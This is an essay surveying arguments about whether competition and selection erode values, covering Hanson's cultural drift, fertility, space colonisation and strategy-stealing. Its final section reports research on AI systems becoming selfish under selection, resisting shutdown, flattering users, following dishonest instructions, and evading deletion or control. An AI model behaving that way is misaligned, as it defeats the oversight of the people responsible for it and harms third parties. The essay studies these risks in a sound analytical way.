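The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that slack is good for values even while it lasts. In a 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argued that behaviour drifts at random when selection weakens, and that most departures from an optimum are bad. Similarly, fish that live in dark caves often lose their sight over many generations, partly because mutations that damage their eyes no longer harm them. Millidge thinks kindness, love and justice came from competition, because groups of cooperators beat people who fought one another. He says the same of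 anger and envy, which lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

But the optimum in this argument is whatever best helps people survive. Random change will usually make people worse at surviving, but whether it makes them morally worse depends on which traits they lose. Competition also produced revenge and hostility to outsiders, and a society with less of either might be less fit but better to live in. Millidge's argument about origins is stronger. Friendship evolved under conditions that rewarded it, and a surplus would not recreate it if it disappeared.

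### The dream time

In his 2009 essay "This is the Dream Time", Hanson predicted that our distant descendants will remember the present era as the time when people were freest to believe strange things and act on values that did nothing for their survival. People can do this now because they are rich enough to survive their mistakes. The essay and several sequels appear in *Our Motives*, an online collection of his posts.

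For most of history, population grew whenever the food supply did, so most people stayed poor. Since the industrial revolution, wealth has grown faster than population. If an economy doubles every 20 years (about 3.5% growth a year) and its population grows by 1% a year, income per person doubles in about 28 years. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have so many children that their numbers also double about every 20 years. If the whole population grew that fast, income per person would stop rising unless the extra people also made the economy grow faster. Hanson expected growth to slow eventually and people to return to living mainly by what helps them survive.

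In a 2021 sequel, Hanson suggested that wealth had changed people's morals by making them overestimate their rank. Before the industrial revolution most societies were about equally poor, so people could have evolved to judge their status by how much they owned. A modern office worker would then feel like a lord. High-ranking animals often settle disputes within their group, and Hanson thought people who feel important similarly become more peaceful and care about a wider circle of others.

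If Hanson is right, the spread of sympathy that Darwin hoped for depends partly on a mistake, and would reverse if people became poor again. But courts, trade and schooling could also explain why violence has fallen and sympathy has spread, and he did not test his explanation against them.

### The argument about cultural drift

The dream-time essay compared the present with the distant past and future. Since 2024 Hanson has asked what happens to a culture during the dream time itself. In an interview for The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he said that some changes follow an evolved programme, as when people behave differently in a crowd, while others spread because the groups that adopt them do better. He calls all other change drift. *Our Big Oops* gives his reasons for thinking that drift now dominates:

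1. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent of one another. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures, whose elites now mostly share one. Selection has fewer alternatives to act on.
2. Customs go out of date sooner. The world's population used to double about every thousand years, while its economy now doubles in less than 20. Activists also change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.
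3. War, famine and disease used to destroy communities whose customs served them badly, but rich and peaceful societies hardly ever die. The main selection left comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.
4. Harmful norms therefore build up faster than selection removes them.

Hanson applies the idea of drift only to norms that people find hard to change alone, such as when to marry or what earns respect. Technology and business methods still improve quickly because one firm can try something new without the others. He suspects that drift has contributed to mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine. Some norms may change at random, while others may return to what came naturally to foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less work, war, religion and self-control.

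In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that modern values are harder to copy because they are more abstract. A child can learn a ritual exactly but has to infer what "freedom" requires by watching other people, and two children may reach different conclusions. He concedes that abstract values cope better with rapid change, so a return to ritual might make matters worse.

His small-scale evidence comes from companies. He told Rutt that company cultures usually get worse with age, even though managers can dismiss people and have a lot of money at stake. He also said that industries improve mostly because better firms replace worse ones. A world culture has no manager with such powers and no rival to replace it.

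The argument is weakest about the past. Hanson writes that when a peasant culture went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it. But Soltis and his colleagues used data from New Guinea, where clans often disappeared, to estimate that a helpful custom would need at least 500 years to spread this way. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson asked five AI language models how much faster a healthy process would correct harmful norms, and settled on a factor of about 5.5. By that estimate, a mistake that once lasted 50 years would now last 275. This is a guess, and its 50-year starting point is a tenth of the New Guinea figure.

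Some harmful customs also lasted a long time when selection was supposedly strong. For most of a thousand years, Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet. Campaigners then largely ended the practice within a few decades, so deliberate reform can correct a norm much faster than selection.

### What falling birth rates show

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility, because healthy animal populations do not normally shrink in times of peace and plenty. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) calculated what would happen if birth rates never recovered towards the level at which each generation replaces itself. The period with more than 2 billion people alive would last only about 400 years, and four fifths of all human births, past and future, would already have happened.

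Having too few children to replace oneself is biologically maladaptive, almost by definition, but it is harder to show that weak cultural selection is responsible. Hanson lists nine ways in which habits that once led to children may no longer do so. For example, contraception lets people have sex without having children, people who want status spend years in education, and pensions support the old as their children once did. These changes could have lowered birth rates even in a world with as many separate cultures as there were in 1700. Hanson claims that selection among those cultures would have corrected the problem sooner.

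Whether low fertility is worth keeping depends on why people have few children. Parents are getting what they want if they stop at two because they expect both to survive and want to give them a good education. Many women also value being able to decide for themselves. But surveys in many rich countries find that people have fewer children than they would like, and one reader told Hanson that his list exactly matched their reasons for not having the children they wanted. Such people have good reason to want different norms even if they don't care about fitness.

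Hanson also expects innovation to stop as the population falls. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a broadly sympathetic essay, disputes this. Hanson relies on models like that of the economist Charles Jones, who said his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think scientific progress now depends more on universities and other institutions than on the number of people. Hanson accepts that cheap AI with human abilities could replace the missing researchers, but he doubted it would arrive within 50 to 100 years, a view that recent progress in AI makes hard to defend.

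### Whether large families will inherit the future

Hanson predicts that the Amish, the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) and similar groups will dominate the world in a few centuries, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would outnumber today's world population in a little under 300 years.

Some researchers expect something similar in the population as a whole, because people from large families tend to have more children. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) objected to the assumption in the UN's forecasts that fertility in richer countries settles at a long-term average. They instead used a model in which children inherit some of their parents' fertility.

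Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) showed in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that passing high fertility from parents to children does not by itself guarantee population growth. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have *F* daughters each, and a share *p* of these daughters also grow up to have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if *pF* is greater than 1.

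| Daughters per woman | Share who also have large families | Growth factor per generation | Size after five generations, starting from 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.40 | 7,963 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.60 | 1,049 |
| 1.2 | 90% | 1.08 | 147 |
| 1.2 | 80% | 0.96 | 82 |

In the last row, the women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves, but the group still shrinks because too many of the daughters choose smaller families. Women who join the group from the rest of the population may not be enough to stop the decline. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, everyone else has an average of 0.33 daughters, and a quarter of those daughters switch to large families. The whole population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. Researchers studying this population would find that fertility clearly runs in families, and might wrongly conclude that growth was bound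 to return.

High-fertility groups are also having fewer children than they used to. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 countries, most of them poor or middle-income, and found that later generations of women had fewer children by age 30 in all but two. Fertility also fell in each of 16 groups within India. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but family size in both groups fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

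Family size is only weakly inherited in most rich countries. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, people have about 4% more children for each extra sibling they have. If people from two-child families have 1.8 children on average, people from six-child families would have about 2.1.

But the effect may grow. Vogl found that differences between families begin to push the overall birth rate up as fertility approaches replacement. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families. Arenberg and colleagues also accept that a group could restore growth if it had enough children and kept enough of them in the group. The Amish have done both for generations, but as a tiny minority that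 can buy land from its neighbours and sell to them. Nobody knows whether 100 million Amish could live the same way.

Values can also change faster than differences in birth rates can spread them. In 2020 Vogl and Jeremy Freese argued that differences in family size had made Americans more conservative about family life than they would have been otherwise. Support for same-sex marriage still rose steeply in the early twenty-first century, largely because people changed their minds.

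### Which values would go

If Hanson is right about which changes drift has caused, stronger selection would tend to reverse them. People would lose some of their leisure, democracy and sexual freedom, and would work harder, worship more, have larger families and perhaps fight more wars. He particularly fears losing open inquiry.

The losses would also depend on the kind of selection. War favours courage and, in some models, hostility to outsiders. Differences in birth rates can favour peaceful people, such as the Amish, who help one another generously and refuse to fight. But the Amish can refuse to fight because other Americans serve in the police and the army. Huxley made a similar point about people who live by the golden rule.

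Slack seems to have made some moral reforms easier, including Britain's decision to give up the slave trade. One reader asked Hanson whether people today would be better off if their culture had stayed as it was in 1500, and pointed out that Europeans of that time would have been horrified by women voting or a black president. Most people now are glad of those changes, but they judge them by values the changes helped form, so their approval is weak evidence that the next five centuries of drift will be as good.

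Hanson does not recommend bringing back the old pressures. He writes that reviving poverty, war and disease might help, but "at obviously severe costs", and that splitting the world into isolated groups would slow innovation. Selection can also have unwanted results. Alexander describes an experiment in which scientists killed off insect populations that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. The insects evolved to eat one another's young instead.

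*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection between cultures is working as it should. The harms Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less liberty, matter only to people who share some of the present culture's values. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* argues that Hanson's reasoning is similarly circular, since he wants to save parts of the culture from selection but blames the culture's decline on resistance to selection.

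Hanson replies that "maladaptive lineages go away". People who want their descendants to achieve anything must first want them to exist. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks survival does not matter, because a society that prizes open inquiry loses it by dying out. But the society also loses open inquiry if it gives it up to survive, so the reply supports adapting only as far as survival requires. Hanson has come to favour combining treasured values with other practices that help a culture last.

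Values can also spread outside the family. For much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, more people died in London than were born there, but migrants kept the city growing and learned its ways. A culture with few children can last this way while other cultures have birth rates above replacement level, but not if every society falls below it.

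## Whether agents with good values can win a long competition

A culture can die out because its values no longer help it survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that intelligent life could also survive and spread while losing everything that makes survival worthwhile. He was answering people who expect evolution to keep improving the world because it has already produced minds, knowledge and wealth.

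Bostrom thought that record was weak evidence. Suppose life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Anyone who looks back on their own planet's history will still see a long run of success, because nobody evolves on the other planets to see the failures. And even if progress was inevitable so far, the conditions that caused it may change.

### How the winners could lose what matters

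Bostrom described two ways this could happen. In the first, people become uploads, which are computer programs that reproduce a particular person's mind from a detailed scan of the brain. An upload could hire an arithmetic program to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic, then hire other programs to choose its words and run its life. Uploads who preferred to do these things themselves would be less efficient, and those who hired programs would gradually replace them. In the end there might be only specialised programs trading with one another. Their society could be rich and ingenious, but none of them would be conscious or able to enjoy the wealth.

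In the second, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because these tastes were useful to their ancestors. Under new conditions, the most successful worker might be one who spends every hour on dull, repetitive tasks.

The argument assumes that minds like ours are not the most efficient kind, though Bostrom accepted that they might be. If an arithmetic program works well only with a language program designed to fit it, whole minds could outcompete collections of parts. The argument also assumes that population will catch up with wealth, so that nobody has resources to spare for inefficiency. Uploads could make adult copies of themselves in moments, and settling space would not add resources fast enough to keep up. Colonists who spread in every direction at the speed of light would have eight times as much space after 200 years as after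 100. A population that doubled every year would grow more than a million trillion trillion times over the same century.

Play and art can show off hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy, but Bostrom doubted that this would preserve them. Much of this display serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Agents could also prove their qualities with less effort, just as banks check borrowers' accounts rather than their watches. And some displays, such as gang violence, are worthless or harmful.

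Bostrom saw no strong reason to think either outcome likely or unlikely. Later writers call this kind of loss value erosion, a term that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits to unpublished notes by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Assadi defines it as competition permanently and drastically reducing what humanity could achieve, whereas an evolutionary future might still turn out well. Assadi adds that stopping the competition later might not undo the damage, because if the competition has already changed what the competitors want, the survivors will choose a future that suits their new values.

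### Contests that agreement could end

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk in 2025 on whether goodness can compete, and discussed it in *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the podcast ForeCast. He starts from the premise that power wins contests and that power is different from goodness. Competition may therefore strip away joy, beauty and leisure, much as a demanding employer cuts holidays to the minimum that keeps staff productive.

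Carlsmith expects machines to eventually do almost all work better than people, but he treats that as separate from his concern that good values might lose even with the best workers on their side. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need to be strong themselves, because the guard's strength serves their values. Machines could likewise serve human values.

He thinks that writers on the subject, including Alexander, have not clearly separated two kinds of contest. One is the multipolar trap, like that of Alexander's fish farmers, which an agreement could end. In the other, one side's values help it win, and that side is happy with the result.

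*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes what could be the largest trap. In its model, colonists settle at a star, build up resources and launch small craft, called seeds, towards other stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to arrive gets it. If colonies differ in how they travel and colonization continues long enough, the colonies at the frontier will be those whose ancestors moved fastest.

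Suppose one colony builds 1,000 seeds and another uses the same resources to build 100 faster ones. If one seed in 100 survives the journey in each case, the first colony founds ten new colonies and the second founds only one, but that one is further ahead. Its descendants can stay in front forever without multiplying. Colonists at the frontier keep building fewer, faster seeds until *N*/*A* falls to 1, where *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. Each colony then uses all its resources to leave, on average, one successor.

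Colonists who wanted to enjoy the stars they reached would all gain by agreeing to go more slowly. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants plunder space or preserve it depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about coordination, because nobody in such a race wants the waste, and better technology may make promises easier to check and enforce. He admits that an agreement would be hard to reach.

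The trap also depends on how far colonists travel in each trip. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If craft can cross very long distances directly, there are few generations and settlement uses limited resources, so selection has less opportunity to favour waste.

### When one side's values help it to win

Agreement is little help against a rival whose goals give it an advantage. Writers usually discuss this problem in terms of the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an AI with alien aims has a strategy for gaining influence over the distant future, an equally powerful group of people could use a similar strategy and gain about as much.

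The name comes from the mathematics of games. In some two-player games, having an extra move never hurts. In these games, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another wants to fill it with paperclips, a stock example of a pointless goal. Both first need energy, factories and allies. They can behave identically while gathering these, so neither goal brings an advantage during that time.

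Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and commenters doubted that it would hold in practice. Wei Dai pointed out that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its owner's wishes may follow them even when they are mistaken, while a rival AI makes better plans. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the distant future, or hand their resources to an AI with other aims because doing so seemed wise at the time.

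Even agents who make no mistakes can be at a disadvantage because of what they value. Carlsmith gives several examples.

| Difference in values | How it can help a rival |
|---|---|
| Power-maximising values | The rival wants growth for its own sake, so it will burn resources that others want to keep |
| Moral constraints | The rival will lie, steal or exploit workers, and good agents will not |
| Vulnerable dependants | Good agents have to protect fragile humans, and the rival has nobody to protect |
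| Indifference to value drift | The rival doesn't care what its successors want, so it spends nothing on making sure they share its values |

Carlsmith calls agents with power-maximising values "locusts", a word he now regrets because it makes them sound like pests. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let colonists reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would agree with its rivals not to do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. A power-maximiser has no such reason to agree, since it wants to burn the galaxy to grow faster.

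*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that countries with strict environmental rules, or laws to protect conscious machines, could fall behind countries without them, and might then relax their standards to keep up. Reckless groups would also be better at blackmail, because a government that cares about its people cannot credibly threaten to destroy everyone.

These examples show that good values could lose to some possible rivals. It is harder to show that they would lose to the rivals they actually meet. Carlsmith concedes that he can imagine whichever opponent is hardest to beat. A cruel agent might also have taboos or dependants that hold it back. There is also no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. But Carlsmith sees a steady pressure towards wanting money or power for its own sake, because agents who come to want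 it that way may gain an edge over the majority, who want it as a means to something else.

### How much a small advantage matters

Suppose a power-maximising group starts with 1% of all resources, and its holdings grow 1% faster in each period than everyone else's. The others start with 99 times as much, so the group catches up after *t* periods, where 1.01<sup>*t*</sup> = 99 and *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01, or about 460.

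| Periods | Group's share if it grows 1% faster | Group's share if it grows 0.1% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 460 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 2.7% |
| 4,600 | over 99.9% | 50% |

If a period is a year, the group takes longer to catch up than the modern world has taken to industrialise. If a period is a month, as it might be for minds that can copy themselves, it catches up in less than 40 years. The advantage also has to last. If everyone runs out of room to grow after 100 periods, the group ends with a share of less than 3%.

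The others need not become poorer. If their holdings grow by 2% a period, they will be about 9,000 times richer by the time the group catches up with them. Bostrom therefore distinguished dying out from holding an ever smaller share. He thought even the second would be a disaster, because the winners would take resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. That follows if the number of good lives is what matters. A shrinking share matters less to someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere.

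However, a shrinking minority might not be safe. Bostrom pointed out that powerful rivals could rob it, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Some of its members, or their children, might adopt the rivals' values. And if people all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to others to pay for them.

War would not necessarily eliminate the minority. Bostrom expected alliances to include agents of both kinds, because each side would need all the help it could get. If advanced agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some of those with good values would probably be on the winning side, and their allies could never betray them.

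### Growing first and spending later

Carlsmith's interviewer imagined gardeners who produce just enough to enjoy life, living beside industrialists who care only about growth. If the gardeners spend all their time gardening, the industrialists will eventually push them aside. But the gardeners could build factories as fast as the industrialists until they have secured some land, and garden afterwards.

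Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, had already made this argument about space. He thought that colonists who wanted to create happy lives could travel almost as fast as those who wanted only to spread, and start creating those lives once there was nowhere left to reach. Their craft would have to carry vast stores of scientific knowledge anyway, so instructions about what to do at the end might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the craft by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the craft would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which would matter far less than accidents such as collisions with dust.

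Selection would also have limited time to work, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach and the race must end. The colonists' values would be much less likely to mutate than an animal's genes, because computers can check copies against one another and correct errors. Shulman accepted that even altruistic colonists would burn some resources for speed if this let them save more in total. But they would stop as the race neared its end, because there would be nothing left to win.

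Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists who controlled much of the frontier and were patient enough, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a spacecraft is a different problem from finding a patient person.

Whether altruists can win depends heavily on the size of their handicap. If burning galaxies made colonists 1% faster, those who did it would gain a lead of 100 million light years over a journey of ten billion, many times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Altruists would have to burn galaxies too or lose the best places to those who did.

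Physics suggests that the handicap could be much smaller. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Nothing can travel faster than light, so more energy could make the probes only about 1% faster. Reaching 99.9% takes only about three times as much energy. Both sides could therefore get very close to the limit without using up a galaxy's resources, unless dust or the difficulty of stopping keeps them well below it.

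Patience would not be enough if conquest were easier than defence, because the altruists would have to keep spending on weapons for as long as the power-maximisers did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that defenders would have the advantage, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and a cloud of dust around a star could destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. But the paper notes that nobody seems to have studied the question thoroughly.

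Altruists also cannot copy a strategy if the strategy is itself the harm they want to prevent. If the fastest-growing society works conscious beings to exhaustion, altruists who imitate it will cause that suffering at once, whatever they plan to do later. Altruists who put off all kindness until the competition ends also fail anyone who needs help in the meantime, and so treat the weak no better than a power-maximiser would.

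### Whether friendship would evolve again

Millidge is more hopeful. He claims that kindness, love and anger at cheats came from competition, so harsher competition might produce them again in creatures very different from us. His argument applies to a world with many competing AIs. If a single AI took control, the outcome would depend on what that AI wanted.

Millidge begins with plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. There are still a great many species, because an organism that puts energy into one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The example is a good reason to doubt that competition would make everything identical, but he accepts that plankton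 presumably have no values, so variety alone is not enough.

Millidge also discusses drives that people share with many other mammals. Friends help one another in trouble, and play and curiosity lead young animals to try things they would otherwise never learn. Human societies added ideas such as honour, duty and justice, which help large groups work together. Unrelated species often evolve similar solutions to the same problem, and Millidge thinks societies of machines might do so too. He thinks they might even invent something like liberalism, which lets people who disagree about most things cooperate on the rest.

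Millidge does not expect this to happen everywhere. He names six conditions, and doubts that future machines would meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Whether machines would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Agents can band together against a bully | Uncertain, because some may be far more capable than others |
| Gains from working together | Agents with completely opposed aims have nothing to trade | Less likely if each machine wants only one thing |
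| A need to prevent cheating | Much of morality exists to deter cheats | Uncertain, because machines that can read each other's minds may make cheating impossible |
| Memory of past dealings | Agents behave better if others will remember what they did | Likely, because machines could remember more than people do |
| Good communication | Large groups have to negotiate | Likely, because machines could exchange thoughts directly |
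| Limits on calculation | Agents who cannot work out every case rely on rules such as "do not steal" | Uncertain, because a powerful enough machine could work out every case |

On the first condition, Millidge points out that being stronger than any single rival is very different from being stronger than all of them together. Coalitions can restrain a leader until the leader can defeat everyone at once.

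The last condition matters most for whether agents would sincerely care about one another. Earlier models explained sincerity as an advantage for people who cannot secretly weigh the gains from betrayal. Millidge similarly describes moral rules as shortcuts for minds that cannot calculate the best moment to cheat. Machines that could calculate it might still always cooperate if cheating never benefited them, but they would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

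Machines might also merge instead of trading. Millidge hopes that a merged mind would need values with wide appeal, since nobody would join one whose aims they disliked. A commenter on the talk replied that the partners need not share any values. A mind devoted to paperclips could absorb a much weaker one devoted to staples by agreeing to care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both might gain from that bargain without becoming any kinder.

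### Kindness for gain and kindness to the weak

Other commenters accepted that cooperation would probably survive but doubted that this was good news. One compared future machines to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements. Those traits are useful to people, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another pointed out that humans cooperate very well with one another but have treated other animals badly. If machines became as powerful relative to people as people are to cattle, they could be loyal to one another and still have no reason to treat people well.

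One commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from two other reasons for being friendly. An agent may work out each time that being friendly benefits it, or it may have worked this out long ago and made it a habit. Habits can look like affection, but people drop them easily when circumstances change, just as they stop using an appointment calendar when they find a better one. An agent that is friendly out of habit would take a little longer to betray an ally than one that calculates each time, but neither cares about the ally for the ally's own sake.

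The commenter thought that evolution gave people a lasting concern for their friends, but that a sufficiently clever AI could act friendly whenever this was useful, without caring about anyone. The same applies to curiosity and play, since a good planner can decide to explore without enjoying it. This is a serious problem for Millidge's view, because his examples are all animals that could not have planned their friendships this way.

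Another objection was that evolution could have solved the same problems differently. A crab's leg and a mouse's leg both work, but they have little else in common. Social instincts that evolved in other creatures might likewise work as well as ours but be very unfamiliar to us.

Someone who appears to be Millidge conceded much of this in a reply, writing that competition can produce goodness, as it did among humans, but does not always. Future minds might commonly cooperate with each other without including humans or holding the values people admire.

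Carlsmith argues that we shouldn't trust competition just because it produced us. In his example, small fish give rise to middle-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish that eat the middle-sized ones. The middle-sized fish can be glad the process got as far as them and still want it to stop there.

### What a world of power-maximisers might be like

Carlsmith is less sure than Bostrom that the winners' world would be empty. Real locusts and cancers are poor models for the winners, because they destroy what they live on and build nothing. A power-maximiser trying to win the universe would need spaceships, deep scientific knowledge and the ability to solve new problems. Its technology would probably be intricate, but that is little comfort if nobody is there to appreciate it.

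Much depends on whether such minds would be conscious, and nobody knows what produces consciousness. Carlsmith thinks it is possible that any intelligent agent with a detailed picture of itself and its surroundings is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without removing abilities that help agents win. He is more doubtful that pleasure and beauty would survive. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants. Some people believe that whatever works well is beautiful, but he does not find missiles beautiful. Love might survive as cooperation, though probably without kindness to the weak. The result might be a varied and changing world, rather like wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying.

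He also rejects the hope that superintelligent winners would discover what is right and then do it. Selection for intelligence would usually favour minds that got mathematics right, but if being wrong about one branch of it made a mind more powerful, strong enough selection for power would favour minds that were wrong about that branch. Similarly, if caring about what is right were even a slight handicap, a long enough competition would produce winners who understood morality perfectly and ignored it. The winners might still choose well if the competition ended before they had stopped caring about what is right.

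## Selection among AI systems

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually rule the world. He expected them to treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. Millidge and Carlsmith mostly discuss what competition would do to machines in the distant future. Other researchers disagree about whether AI systems are already evolving and whether depending on people would make the systems kind.

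### The case that selection will make AI selfish

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argued that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems vary, because a bank, an army and a student want different things from them.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and training data and imitate their rivals.
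3. Some systems spread faster than others, because more people adopt them or fewer people switch them off.
4. Selfish systems tend to spread fastest.
5. Competition keeps companies and governments from holding such systems back.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions for selection. They are hard to deny, but selection can occur without producing anything dangerous. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome and rivals then copied Chrome, yet web browsers have not become a threat. The conclusion therefore depends on the last two steps.

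Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it can do everything the first can and can also commit crimes when that is profitable. An AI that is hard to remove from a company's daily work will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. And if users reward answers they believe to be right, an AI that agrees with their mistakes may do better than one that corrects them.

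Hendrycks expects people to give such systems more and more freedom. For example, a manager checks an AI's work carefully at first, finds no errors for months and stops checking. Rivals who do the same save money, so more cautious managers have to stop checking too. Eventually AI systems may design their successors, and thousands of AI generations could pass in one human generation.

He then considers whether the mechanisms that made people cooperative could also protect them from AIs. Returning favours works only while each side has something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kinship would lead AIs to favour other AIs over people, who are more closely related to cows than to any machine. Rivalry between groups would help people only if groups that included them beat groups made up entirely of AIs. A very intelligent AI might discover what is right, but this would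 protect people only if moral truths exist, those truths are good for people, and the AI acts on them.

This is a good argument against expecting AIs to be kind to people merely because they cooperate with one another, but it is a weaker argument that they will be selfish, because it mostly leaves out who decides which systems get copied.

### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raised this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, arguing that AI development may meet Lewontin's minimal conditions without much resembling evolution in the wild. Animals inherit small, unplanned changes from one or two parents, whereas engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from many companies at once and can partly foresee the results.

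Some writers prefer to compare AI systems to domestic animals. Dogs have been under intense selection, since a breeder may let only a few in each litter have puppies, but breeders have usually chosen dogs that don't bite. AI companies similarly have customers and regulators who want helpful, obedient products, so even intense competition can produce docile AI.

However, docility towards an owner does not guarantee kindness to others, and people have also bred dogs to fight. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), described by Ao and Wu, machines were much more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. People also asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal instead of exact instructions. Customers may therefore choose obedient AI that harms third parties, just as New York drivers chose garages that ignored their cars'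 pollution.

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. If very capable AIs "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed to survive, selection would favour those that resisted being switched off. They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about how likely AIs are to go feral.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that selection among AI systems could happen soon. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does.

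Selection has already produced cheating among very simple programs, without anyone choosing which ones survived. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer called Tierra with copies of a short program that did nothing but copy itself. Mutations soon produced parasites, which were about half as long and used their neighbours' instructions to reproduce. Other programs became immune to the parasites, and some exploited them in turn. None of these programs was intelligent, and the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain, so a system could exploit people without being cleverer than they are.

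Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI is as safe as breeding animals. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which did not help the animals escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for systems that can evade that control.

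Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading across the internet, and one in a thousand can hide from a tool that deletes 99% of the others. After the tool runs once, the 1,000 copies that can hide and about 10,000 others remain, so the share that can hide has risen from 0.1% to 9%. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate and the tool runs again, the share rises to 91%. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

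Boudry answered in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues regard the system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems, so people still decide what counts as success.

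Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls breeding once developers let anyone download and modify their models. Some users will want AI that attracts attention or breaks into computers. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and hunters bred dogs without any central plan, and they produced many varieties rather than a single vicious type. A criminal who trains an AI to steal is still a breeder, but that AI still harms people, and a criminal has much more reason than a company to release an AI that copies itself.

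Boudry also doubts that intelligence makes AI harder to control, noting that chess programs have far surpassed every human player and have never tried to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while companies now give AI agents access to email, code and money, so the comparison shows less than he suggests.

### What recent behaviour shows

Boudry and his critics also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that animals deceive when it helps them or their genes survive, and that a language model has nothing comparable at stake. When a model lies, he says, it is imitating human writing. He adds that developers retrain models that misbehave, so dishonesty reduces a model's chances of spreading.

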